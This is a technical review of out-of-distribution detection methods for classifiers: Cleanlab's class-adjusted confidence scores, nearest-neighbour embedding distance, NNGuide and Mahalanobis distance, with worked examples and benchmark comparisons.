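Z = 1 + sum of (c_max − c_k) over all classes

In the example, Z is 1 + 0 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 1.60. Since c_max and Z are constants, adjusted MSP ranks inputs by their largest value of p_k − c_k. If all the averages are equal, step 3 adds back what step 2 subtracted and Z is 1, so the probabilities don't change. The correction therefore depends only on differences between the class averages, not on whether the classifier is overconfident in general.

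Adjusted MSP is equivalent to giving each class its own probability threshold. If the detector accepts an image whenever its largest p_k − c_k is at least −0.3, an image passes if its probability is at least 0.65 for banana, 0.30 for gecko or 0.40 for iguana. The class that meets its threshold need not be the one the classifier predicts.

This can make the detector too lenient on classes with low averages. With three classes, the top probability is always at least one third, so at a threshold of −0.3 the detector can never flag an image whose top class is gecko. The correction also limits how typical a banana can look. A banana with a probability of 100% has a difference of only 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the gecko-like image at 70%, so the banana ranks as more atypical. Both images pass at this threshold, but ranking errors like this one can lower the AUROC.

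The adjusted probabilities are a weighted average of the original prediction and a fixed set of probabilities. The prediction has a weight of 1/Z, which is 62.5% in this example. The fixed set gives each class a share in proportion to c_max − c_k, which works out to 0 for banana, 0.58 for gecko and 0.42 for iguana. Adjusted entropy is highest when the adjusted probabilities are equal, which happens when the original prediction is about 0.53 for banana, 0.18 for gecko and 0.28 for iguana, rather than equal across classes.

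### Why the averages need held-out examples

An overfitted network gives nearly every training example a probability close to 1 for its own label. Averages computed on those examples are also close to 1, so the correction nearly vanishes. If the three averages above were 0.999, 0.99 and 0.995, the adjusted MSPs of the two images would be 0.69 and 0.70 instead of 0.44 and 0.66. The classifier may still be far less confident about new geckos than about new bananas, but averages from the training data would not reflect that difference.

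Cleanlab's *Computing Out-of-Sample Predicted Probabilities with Cross-Validation*, a guide written for finding label errors, warns that a model's predicted probabilities for its own training data are often far too confident. It recommends splitting the data into several parts and, for each part, training a copy of the model on the other parts and using it to predict the part left out.

Cleanlab's own instructions for OOD detection don't follow this advice. Tkachenko and colleagues say to compute the averages from the training data, without asking for held-out predictions. Cleanlab's tutorial trains a classifier on 5,000 animal photographs and computes the averages on the same photographs. It mislabels the classifier's 97% accuracy on these images as accuracy on "held-out" data.

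Training several copies of a large network may take too much compute. The deployer can instead run the deployed classifier on labelled ID examples kept out of training, which also measures the confidence of the model in use. Estimating the average confidence for a rare class requires enough of these examples. A class that makes up 2% of 1,000 held-out examples has only 20, and if their probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of about 0.07.

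### The library code

The code in Cleanlab's *label quality utils* matches the published adjustment. It subtracts the averages, adds the largest average, then divides each input's results by their sum. The article's formula for MSP mistakenly uses "arg max", which would return the number of the top class instead of its probability, but the library correctly uses the maximum.

To use held-out data, a user can pass its predicted probabilities and labels to the library's `fit` function, or supply precomputed averages through the `confident_thresholds` option. Every class should appear in the labels. If one is missing, Cleanlab's code sets its average to 2, which is higher than any probability. The missing class then effectively never has the largest p_k − c_k, and c_max becomes 2, which distorts the adjusted entropy.

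Cleanlab warns against using the correction with GEN, and users can turn it off by setting `adjust_pred_probs` to false. Cleanlab gives no reason, but the formulas suggest one. GEN depends on small departures from a probability of 100%, and the correction can hide them. In the three-class example, the correction lowers a banana prediction from 100% to 62.5% and divides the rest between gecko and iguana.

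### Cleanlab's two benchmarks

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the correction with Swin Transformer classifiers on two pairs of datasets, CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 and MNIST with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They trained a classifier on one dataset in each pair and mixed that dataset's test images with an equal number from the other. They compared the AUROC of MSP and entropy with and without the correction.

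The first benchmark used the original training sets, whose classes are equal in size, and the second used versions with unequal classes. In the three ten-class datasets, six classes each had 2% of the training examples and four each had 22%. In CIFAR-100, 90 classes each had 0.63% and ten each had 4.25%.

They report a clear improvement for "many" of the dataset pairs, which implies that some pairs showed little or none. In a later summary, Tkachenko and Mueller call the detection "significantly better" without that qualification. A search found no text version of the AUROC figures, which appear only as images on Cleanlab's page and in the Towards AI version of the article. It also did not find the code repository that should reproduce them. It is therefore unclear how large the gain was, or how much larger it was with unequal classes.

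The design also limits what we can conclude about severe imbalance, because the largest classes were 11 times the size of the smallest in the ten-class datasets and about 7 times in CIFAR-100, whereas academic benchmarks often use a ratio of 100.

### Academic work on class imbalance

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, examined the errors of three detectors on a version of CIFAR-10 with that ratio. The ID images that the detectors wrongly flagged tended to come from rare classes. When the detectors wrongly accepted OOD images, the classifier tended to assign those images to common classes.

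Cleanlab's correction makes the detector less likely to flag images in classes with low average confidence and more likely to flag them in classes with high average confidence. If the classifier is less confident about rare classes, this should reduce both false flags in rare classes and missed OOD images in common ones. The correction should also cause few additional misses in rare classes if the classifier assigns few OOD images to them. It may cause more misses when a class has low average confidence because it resembles other classes. For example, the classifier would probably assign a lizard species missing from the training data to one of the lizard classes, where the corrected detector is least likely to flag it.

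*Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest academic counterpart. The method subtracts each class's share of the training data from its predicted probability and uses the largest difference as the score, and a low score suggests OOD. The share replaces c_k, so this version needs no predictions on labelled examples. If the labels are unavailable, the shares can be estimated from the classifier's predictions.

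Their argument starts from the fact that MSP is lowest when all classes are equally probable. Suppose 90% of a classifier's training images are cats and 10% are dogs. If an OOD image carries no information about which class it resembles, an ideal classifier should predict the training shares, 90% cat and 10% dog. MSP would then be high (0.9), while the corrected score would be zero, its lowest possible value. The argument assumes that OOD inputs are independent of the known classes, which is doubtful for a truck that looks more like a horse than a frog, and more so for near-OOD inputs.

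In their main experiment, subtracting the shares raised MSP's average AUROC across four OOD datasets only from 60.0% to 60.7%. The classifier was a ResNet-101 trained on a heavily imbalanced selection from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With that many classes, the average share is only 0.1%, so the subtraction hardly changes most probabilities. Cleanlab's averages can differ far more. They can differ even when all classes are the same size, whereas subtracting equal shares doesn't change the ranking. Cleanlab's correction is therefore stronger, but the experiment did not include it.

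Jiang and colleagues had much more success with a second correction, which multiplies an existing score by

1 − cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the class shares

The weight is close to zero when the predicted probabilities resemble the class shares in the training data. Adding the weight raised the average AUROC of the energy score from 59.9% to 73.0% and that of ODIN from 60.7% to 77.7%. The paper's formula for the reweighted ODIN omits the change to the input, leaving only MSP with temperature scaling. At ODIN's default temperature of 1,000, the scaled MSP hardly varies between inputs, so the weight would determine nearly all of the ranking. If the experiments used that default, a deployer with only predicted probabilities and class shares could get most of the benefit. This weighting seems worth testing alongside Cleanlab's correction on a classifier trained on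 imbalanced data.

Most other work changes how the classifier is trained. Liu, Fu and colleagues derive a factor by which imbalance distorts the estimated probability that an input is ID. Simplified, it is the average over all classes of p_k divided by the class's share of the training data. In Cleanlab's ten-class design, the factor is 5 when the classifier assigns probability 1 to a class with a 2% share, and 0.45 when it assigns probability 1 to a class with a 22% share. Multiplying the estimated probability by this factor makes the detector more likely to accept inputs predicted to be in the rare class and less likely to accept those predicted to be in the common one. Since a factor of 5 could push a probability above 1, their method learns a scaling for each class during training and penalises results above 1.

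Training on outlier data seems to improve detection more than correcting for imbalance does. On the imbalanced CIFAR-10, MSP had an AUROC of 72.3%, while outlier exposure, which also trains the network on unrelated images, had 89.8%. Adding the paper's correction to two methods designed for imbalanced data raised their AUROCs from 91.0% to 92.9% and from 93.3% to 93.6%.

Researchers still disagree about what the network should predict for those outliers. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) argues that equal probabilities are an ineffective target when class sizes are uneven, and gives outliers their own class. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents equal probabilities as a possible target.

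There are fewer options for a deployed classifier that cannot be retrained, because the method must work on a pretrained model. Jiang and colleagues' method does, although *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes it for working only on such models. The same paper describes research on OOD detection under imbalance as limited.

Using embeddings instead of probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. In *MARVEL*, a study of medical images, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) explain that rare classes have few embeddings and that these lie too close to those of common classes, which makes distances to rare classes unstable. They train three classifiers, one favouring common classes, one favouring rare classes and one favouring neither, along with a separate outlier detector.

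## Scoring an input by its distance to the nearest training embeddings

KNN distance, the score Kuan and Mueller recommended, measures how far an input's embedding is from the nearest training embeddings. A large distance suggests that the input is OOD. Cleanlab's library uses this score whenever the user supplies embeddings.

### The calculation

The method has five steps:

1. Run every training example through the trained network and extract its embedding.
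2. Store these embeddings.
3. Run the new input through the same network to get its embedding.
4. Find the K stored embeddings with the smallest cosine distance to it.
5. Average those K distances.

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries. For example, the cosine of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so their cosine distance is 0.04.

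Suppose the stored set has only three embeddings, each with two numbers, and K is 2. The table shows the distances for two new inputs.

| Stored embedding | Distance from (0.6, 0.8) | Distance from (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.04 | 1.80 |
| (0, 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.12 | 1.40 |

The input (0.6, 0.8) has a low average distance because it lies between two of the three stored embeddings, while (−1, 0) has a high one because it points away from all three. The calculation doesn't use the class labels, although the labels shaped the embeddings during training.

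### Distance as a rough estimate of density

If an input has K training examples close by, the training data is dense around it. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, give the standard formula for turning this into an estimate:

density ≈ K / (n × c × r^(m − 1))

Here n is the number of stored embeddings, r is the distance to the K-th nearest one, m is the number of dimensions in an embedding and c is a constant. The numerator divided by n is the share of the data within distance r, and the rest of the denominator is the volume that this share occupies. The exponent is m − 1 because embeddings scaled to length one lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions.

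The estimate is very rough. With 512 numbers per embedding, raising r by 1% lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 160. The estimate approaches the true density as the data grows, but part of the error bound is (K/n)^(1/(m − 1)), which is 0.987 even for 50 neighbours among 50,000 images. Real embeddings may vary in far fewer than 512 directions, which would make the estimate better than this bound suggests. But a detector only has to rank inputs, and ranking by r gives the same order as ranking by the estimated density.

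Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding r is equivalent to thresholding the estimated probability that an input is ID. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions of the training data. This assumption is doubtful for near-OOD inputs, which tend to fall in or near those regions.

Distances between raw pixel values are much less useful. Shifting a photo of a dog two pixels to the left changes a large share of its pixel values, while photos of a deer and a horse on the same green field may have similar ones. Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, report that nearest neighbours work poorly on raw images but well on embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet. In one test, they stored images from a single CIFAR-10 class and treated the other nine classes as anomalies. Nearest neighbours on the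 embeddings averaged an AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 62.0% for an older method applied to the pixels.

Their results were much worse when the stored images covered nine classes and only the tenth was new, with an average AUROC of 71.7%. The network had never been trained to separate these classes. Tkachenko and Mueller advise fine-tuning a network as a classifier on the labelled training data before using its embeddings. A deployer with a trained classifier has already done this.

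### Cleanlab's scores

Cleanlab converts the average distance into a score between 0 and 1 with a function called `transform_distances_to_scores`:

score = exp(−t × average distance / scaling factor)

The setting t is 1 by default. The scaling factor is normally the median of the training examples' average distances, each computed without the example's distance to itself. In the example above, the three stored embeddings have average distances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, so the scaling factor is 0.6. The input (0.6, 0.8) then scores exp(−0.2), or 0.82, and (−1, 0) scores 0.10.

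A low score indicates that an input is OOD, the reverse of the distance. The exponential always falls as the distance rises, so the ranking of inputs from typical to atypical stays the same, as does the AUROC. The code deliberately creates ties only for distances within rounding error of zero, which all get a score of 1. A training example at the median distance scores 0.37, so a score of 0.3 or 0.4 doesn't suggest that an input is OOD.

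Several details of the library affect the numbers:

- Cleanlab uses ten neighbours by default, and cosine distance only for embeddings with more than three numbers. For the two-number example it would use ordinary straight-line distance, unless the user supplied a search object set to cosine distance.
- Cleanlab's older code had no scaling factor and would give the two inputs 0.89 and 0.25. A threshold chosen with that version doesn't carry over to the current one.
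- If the user supplies a search object that already holds the training embeddings, the library computes the scaling factor from whatever data it scores first. If that is a single input, its score is 0.37 however strange it is, unless its distance is practically zero.

Scoring the training data first only partly solves the last problem. With a supplied search object, each training example counts as its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, which makes the training data look more tightly packed than it is. Scoring a batch of held-out ID examples first is safer.

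### The K-th neighbour instead of the average

Sun and colleagues scale every embedding to length one and score an input by its straight-line distance to the K-th nearest neighbour alone. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance, so both distances pick the same neighbours. In the worked example, the second-nearest neighbours are at cosine distances of 0.2 and 1.8, or straight-line distances of 0.63 and 1.90. Sun and colleagues found that the K-th distance and the average distance performed about equally well on ImageNet. They preferred the K-th distance because it fits the density formula.

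Scaling the embeddings to the same length matters far more. Without it, FPR95 on ImageNet rose from 38% to about 99%, so the detector accepted nearly every OOD image as ID. This happens because ID images tend to have longer embeddings, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose the stored embeddings have length 10. An ID embedding of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to its nearest neighbour is at a distance of 10. An OOD embedding of length 5 with a similarity of only 0.3 is at a distance of 9.7, so it looks slightly more typical. Cosine distance avoids this error because it ignores length.

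The table shows their results for an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, averaged over five OOD datasets, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, averaged over four. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding is from the class averages, allowing for how much embeddings vary in each direction.

| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
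| MSP | 57.7% | 90.9% | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| Energy | 38.0% | 93.1% | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% | 86.5% | 87.4% | 55.5% |
| KNN distance (K-th neighbour) | 29.2% | 94.6% | 54.7% | 84.4% |

KNN distance was best on both measures for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it had a lower average FPR95 than energy, but only because of a dataset of close-up textures, where its FPR95 was 11% compared with 54% for energy. On the other three datasets, which show plants, animals and scenes, energy did better by 4 to 13 points.

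The paper's headline figure is larger, a drop of 24.8 points in FPR95 on ImageNet when KNN distance replaces Mahalanobis distance. That comparison uses a network trained by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the embeddings of images from the same class. KNN distance had an FPR95 of 38.5% on that network. A detector added to an ordinary classifier should get results closer to those in the table.

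### Choosing K

Sun and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 5,000 and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The three datasets have about 5,000, 500 and 1,000 training images per class, so these values aren't a fixed share of the class size. But K should shrink with the stored set. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet embeddings, the best K fell from 1,000 to 10, and FPR95 was almost the same as with the full set (54.3% and 54.7%).

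Smaller values of K have worked well in other studies. Bergman and colleagues usually got the best results with two neighbours, though the differences were small. Kuan and Mueller used ten, and the AUROC varied by no more than about four points between K = 5 and K = 100. Choosing the K that best predicted class labels brought them no noticeable benefit. Ten therefore seems a reasonable starting value, though larger values may also be worth trying when the stored set is very large.

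### Had researchers neglected the method?

Sun and colleagues released their paper in April 2022 and claimed that it was the first study to explore and demonstrate nearest-neighbour distance for OOD detection. It appeared that summer at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Kuan and Mueller, whose paper appeared in a workshop at the same conference, nonetheless wrote that other studies had neglected KNN distance and that they were unsure why. Tkachenko and Mueller repeated this in Cleanlab's later summary.

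Kuan and Mueller cite four earlier sources for the score, the oldest from 2002. In one of them, Bergman and colleagues averaged the squared straight-line distances to the nearest embeddings, which gives exactly twice Kuan and Mueller's score when the embeddings have length one. Bergman and colleagues also complained, in 2020, that most recent papers on image anomalies left the method out.

Some of the earlier work used trained classifiers:

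- *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (2017) estimated the density of similarly labelled training examples around an input from its nearest neighbours in the embedding, as a measure of confidence in the predicted class.
- *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) used a nearest-neighbour score on a classifier's features as a baseline for detecting new classes.
- *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) compared inputs with the training data at every layer of a network. For inputs from unknown classes or with geometric distortions, its credibility measure was below 10%, while the network's own confidence was 20% to 50%.

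*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) came closest to the later papers. For networks trained without class labels, it scored an image by multiplying the length of that image's embedding by its cosine similarity to the nearest training image. Sun and colleagues include CSI in their comparison, yet state that no earlier work had investigated nearest neighbours for this problem.

"Neglected" fairly describes the method's place in benchmarks, where papers routinely compared new detectors with MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance but not with KNN distance. The claim to be first is too strong. Sun and colleagues added evidence that the score works on ImageNet and with several kinds of network, and they explained why the embeddings need scaling.

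### Adding the predictions

Since the classifier also produces probabilities, a detector could use them together with the embeddings. Kuan and Mueller tested two ways of doing so.

KNN DistPred appends the predicted probabilities to the embedding and computes KNN distance on the longer vector. For a Swin Transformer with ten classes, the vector grows from 1,024 numbers to 1,034. The results were almost identical to those of plain KNN distance. Kuan and Mueller explain that the network computes the probabilities from the embedding, so they add no new information. Scale may also play a part, because the probabilities form a vector of length at most one. If the embedding has length 20, they account for at most 0.25% of the squared length and hardly affect the angle.

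KNN Prediction uses the embeddings only to find the K neighbours. It then averages the neighbours' predicted probabilities and computes the cross-entropy between the input's probabilities p and this average q:

KNN Prediction = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + … )

The KNN Prediction score is high if the input's prediction differs from its neighbours' predictions, or if they agree but are all uncertain. Suppose the classifier gives a truck a 98% probability of being a horse and 2% of being a deer, and its neighbours average 95% and 5%. The score is only 0.11, however far away those neighbours are. KNN Prediction therefore fails on confident mistakes much as entropy does, and it generally did worse than KNN distance in tests.

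### Nearest neighbour guidance

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use multiplication to combine classifier scores with distance information. They argue that the two fail on different inputs. If the known classes are cats and dogs, a fox may fall in the narrow gap between them. The classifier is unsure about the fox, but KNN distance misses it because it is close to many training images. The classifier may be confident about an input far from all the training data, but that input's KNN distance is large.

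Their method, NNGuide, starts from a classifier score s for which high values mean ID. By default this is the negative energy, the log-sum-exp of the logits. The calculation is:

1. Compute s for every stored example as well as for the new input.
2. Multiply each stored example's s by its cosine similarity to the new input.
3. Average the K largest products to get the guidance term G.
4. Multiply G by the new input's own s.

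A low result suggests that the input is OOD. In the worked example, suppose the stored embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) have s values of 10, 8 and 2. For the input (0.6, 0.8), the products are 6, 7.68 and 1.6, so with K = 2 the guidance term is 6.84. For (−1, 0), the products are −10, −6.4 and 0, so the term is −3.2. If both inputs have an s of 9, energy alone would rank them equally, but their NNGuide scores are 61.6 and −28.8.

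The first input's neighbours have also changed. The training embedding (0, 1) is nearer to it than (1, 0), but NNGuide doesn't select (0, 1) because the classifier's confidence on that example was low. Park and colleagues intend this, reasoning that low-confidence training examples may be outliers.

They stored 1% of the ImageNet training images and set K to 10. With a ResNet-50, their method's average FPR95 over five OOD datasets was 27.8%, compared with 40.0% for energy and 42.7% for KNN distance. With RegNet, a larger network, the figures were 16.5%, 24.7% and 31.3%. On the ResNet-50, multiplying energy by plain KNN similarity gave 33.5%, and the guidance term alone gave 30.3%. Most of the improvement over KNN distance therefore came from weighting the neighbours by confidence.

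NNGuide depends heavily on the classifier score it starts from. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, it lowered FPR95 only from 66.3% to 64.6%, which Park and colleagues attribute to a weak network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* explains how NNGuide can fail even when the embeddings form clear clusters. The energy score grows with the length of the input's embedding, but the cosine similarity doesn't depend on it. If an OOD input has a similarity of 0.7 to its neighbours and an ID input has a similarity of 1, they get the same final score when the OOD input's base score is about 43% higher.

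The formula also requires s to be positive. Log-sum-exp is negative when all the logits are far enough below zero, and a negative s times a negative G would give a positive score, making a very unfamiliar input look typical.

### Duplicates in the stored set

KNN distance measures how typical an input is relative to the stored embeddings, so flaws in that set affect the score. If the embedding (0, 1) in the worked example appeared twice, both of the nearest neighbours of (−1, 0) would be at distance 1, and its average distance would fall from 1.4 to 1.0. The input would appear more typical even though the training data were no more varied.

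Duplicates also hide unusual training images. Cleanlab's *knn_graph* documentation describes a correction that sets the distance between exact duplicates to zero and puts them first in each other's neighbour lists. The correction makes the distances consistent but doesn't remove the effect of the copies. With K = 10, an image that occurs 11 times has only its own copies as neighbours, so it gets a score of 1 however unusual it is. If more than half of the training examples were like this, the median distance would be zero, and nearly every new input would get a score that rounds to 0.

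The correction doesn't cover near-duplicates, such as successive frames of a video. It is better to remove both duplicates and near-duplicates before storing the embeddings, or to keep only one frame out of many.

### Mislabelled and atypical examples

A training image of a dog mislabeled "cat" does little direct harm, because the score ignores labels and the stored embedding still comes from a real dog. The wrong label can do indirect harm if it distorted the embeddings during training. A truck labeled "horse" is worse, because it puts an OOD example in the stored set, and new trucks may resemble it.

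The damage depends on the number of stored trucks and on whether the detector uses the average distance to the K nearest neighbours or only the distance to the Kth. Suppose K is 10, and a new truck is 0.02 from every stored truck and 0.5 from the nearest animals. One stored truck lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.45, which may not matter. Nine lower it to 0.07, and the new truck will probably pass. The distance to the tenth neighbour is still 0.5, since that neighbour is an animal. With ten stored trucks, both scores fall to 0.02 and neither version would detect the new truck.

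Bergman and colleagues cleaned unlabelled training sets that contained some anomalies by computing each image's KNN distance to the rest of the set and discarding the 50% of images with the largest distances. On CIFAR-10, this recovered much of the accuracy lost to contamination. Discarding half the images is drastic for a classifier with many classes, because images from rare or varied classes would probably be among the first removed.

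A milder option is to look at the most atypical training images before storing them. Cleanlab's tutorial does this with the animal photographs from CIFAR-10, using the same score it later applies to new images. The most atypical images are odd-looking animals. A deployer would want to keep those, since they belong to the known classes, and remove only images that don't belong to any known class.

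### Sparse classes

Rare classes cause the opposite problem by making ordinary inputs look atypical. If a class has only four stored examples and K is 10, at least six neighbours must come from other classes. Suppose a new member of the class is 0.05 from each of those four examples and 0.6 from each of the other six neighbours. Its average distance is 0.38, and its distance to the Kth neighbour is 0.6. With K = 4, both would be 0.05.

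The K-th distance is low only if an input has at least K close neighbours, while fewer close neighbours can still lower the average. That makes the K-th distance more resistant to a few stray trucks but more likely to flag inputs from rare classes. Keeping K below the size of the smallest class helps, but this may be impossible if the deployer stores only a small random sample of the training embeddings. A class with 100 training images would have about one left in a 1% sample, so it may be better to sample each class separately and keep a larger share of the rare ones.

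Even a class with enough examples may be spread out. If stored frogs are typically 0.05 from their neighbours and stored birds 0.20, an ordinary new bird 0.20 from its neighbours ranks as more atypical than a truck 0.12 from the nearest frogs. The baseline in *Novelty Detection with GAN* corrects for this by dividing an input's KNN distance by its neighbours' own KNN distances. The bird then gets 0.20 / 0.20 = 1 and the truck gets 0.12 / 0.05 = 2.4, so the truck ranks as more atypical.

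With this correction, an OOD input whose nearest neighbours are themselves isolated will get a low ratio and may pass. Local outlier factor is an older method that also compares an input's surroundings with those of its neighbours. Sun and colleagues tested it against plain KNN distance on the same CIFAR-10 embeddings, and it did much worse, with an FPR95 of 40.1% compared with 11.1%. CIFAR-10 has equal class sizes, so the method had little chance to help with rare classes in this test. A deployer with uneven classes can check whether the correction is worth trying by comparing the KNN distances of held-out ID examples across classes.

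NNGuide's weighting could make matters worse for rare classes. If the classifier is less confident about them, their stored examples get lower weights and do less to make new members of those classes look typical.

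## Scoring an input by its distance to the class averages

A detector can average the embeddings in each class and score an input by its distance to the nearest average, rather than to individual training examples as KNN distance does. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the standard version, which uses Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance measures an offset in any direction relative to how much embeddings normally vary in that direction.

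### The calculation

The method has five steps, the first three of which need labelled training examples:

1. For each class c, average the embeddings of its training examples to get μ_c.
2. Subtract from every training embedding the average of its own class.
3. Compute one covariance matrix, Σ, from these differences, pooling all the classes.
4. For a new input with embedding z, compute the squared distance to each class average.
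5. Take the smallest of these distances as the score.

The squared distance is

d_c = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

A high score suggests that the input is OOD, but Lee and colleagues negate the score so that ID inputs score higher.

The diagonal of the covariance matrix gives the variance of each number in the embedding, and the other entries show how pairs of numbers vary together. If embeddings have two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25, the squared distance for an offset of (x, y) from the class average is x²/4 + y²/0.25.

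| Offset from the class average | Straight-line distance | Standard deviations | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |

The shorter offset is more atypical because embeddings in this class rarely lie far from the average in the second direction. If the embedding's coordinates are correlated, rotating the axes to the eigenvectors of Σ gives uncorrelated coordinates. The distance is again a sum of squared offsets, each divided by the variance in its direction.

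### The Gaussian assumption

The method treats each class as a Gaussian distribution with its own average and the same covariance as every other class. Lee and colleagues justify this by a link to softmax. Under the assumption, the log density of an embedding in class c is a constant minus half of d_c, and d_c expands to

zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in z, like the logits from a network's last layer. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance would therefore produce an ordinary softmax classifier.

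The converse doesn't hold, because other distributions also lead to linear logits. But the derivation does show that if an input is unusual in a way that raises its squared Mahalanobis distance to every class average by the same amount, the increase cancels in the softmax and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

As further support for Gaussian classes, Lee and colleagues classified images by the nearest class average and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on three datasets. This evidence is weak, since accuracy depends only on which average is nearest.

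They then tested the score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as OOD inputs.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| With an altered input | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| With several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| With both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

Plain Mahalanobis distance did much worse than ODIN, and the method's best results came from two additions. One alters the pixels slightly to bring the embedding closer to its nearest class average, much as ODIN alters them to raise MSP. The other computes a distance at each of several layers and combines the distances using weights learned from validation samples.

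Later work usually drops both additions and uses only the last layer's embedding. Including the extra layers can make detection worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, found that it lowered the average AUROC from 87% to 56% on one ImageNet classifier.

### How uninformative directions swamp the score

Every direction adds to the distance, whether or not it helps to distinguish ID from OOD inputs. If the Gaussian model is right, each direction adds 1 on average to an ID input's squared distance. For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the squared distance then averages about 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. A near-OOD input may be unusual in only a few directions, and random variation in the others can hide the difference.

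Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) simulated this in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Two ID classes had averages of −1 and 1 in the first of 1,024 directions, and the OOD inputs were centred on −3 and 3. The standard deviation was 0.25 in every direction, so a typical OOD input was eight standard deviations from the nearest class average in the first direction. That direction alone would separate ID from OOD inputs almost perfectly. But the squared Mahalanobis distance sums the squared deviations in all 1,024 directions, so the eight standard deviations add only 64 to a total of about 1,024, and the AUROC was 83%.

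Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training embeddings, ignoring the labels. If d_0 is the squared distance to the average of that Gaussian, using its own covariance, then

relative distance = smallest d_c − d_0

This comes from asking how much better a class explains the input than the training data as a whole does. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

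log p_c(z) − log p_0(z) = ½ (d_0 − d_c) + constant

The constant is the same for all classes and inputs, so the class with the highest ratio is the one with the smallest d_c − d_0. In the simulation, the other 1,023 directions have nearly the same distribution in each class as in the whole dataset, so their contributions cancel. In the first direction, the single Gaussian has an average of 0 and a variance of about 1.06. An OOD input at 3 has a relative distance of 64 − 8.5 = 55.5, while an ID input at 1 has one of about −0.9. Using the relative distance raised the AUROC to 100%.

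Real embeddings showed a similar pattern. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs, the embeddings of the two datasets differed clearly in the 120 directions with the highest variance and hardly at all in the rest. The table gives the AUROC for this test and others. The DNA classifiers identify known bacteria, and their OOD inputs come from unknown ones. The last classifier sorts users' requests by intent.

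| Classifier | OOD inputs | Mahalanobis | Relative | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| DNA, trained from scratch | New bacteria | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned ViT | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned ViT | CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
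| DNA, fine-tuned BERT | New bacteria | 55.9% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Requests, fine-tuned BERT | Other requests | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

The relative distance helped every network trained from scratch, but three of these four fine-tuned networks did slightly better without it. The gains were largest for pretrained networks before any fine-tuning, at 3 to 17 points. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish between classes. (They also report a fine-tuned BiT network on CIFAR-100, but its figures are identical to those before fine-tuning, probably because of a copying error.)

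Plain Mahalanobis distance also became worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as the DNA classifier's accuracy improved. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, but the AUROC for plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 66% to 53%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy.

If an input is unusual in a direction that all the classes share, d_c and d_0 rise together, and the subtraction cancels the evidence that the input is unusual. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports results for an ImageNet ResNet-50 that may show this effect. With the relative distance, FPR95 fell from 70% to 58% on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset, but its average over five datasets rose from 50% to 63%.

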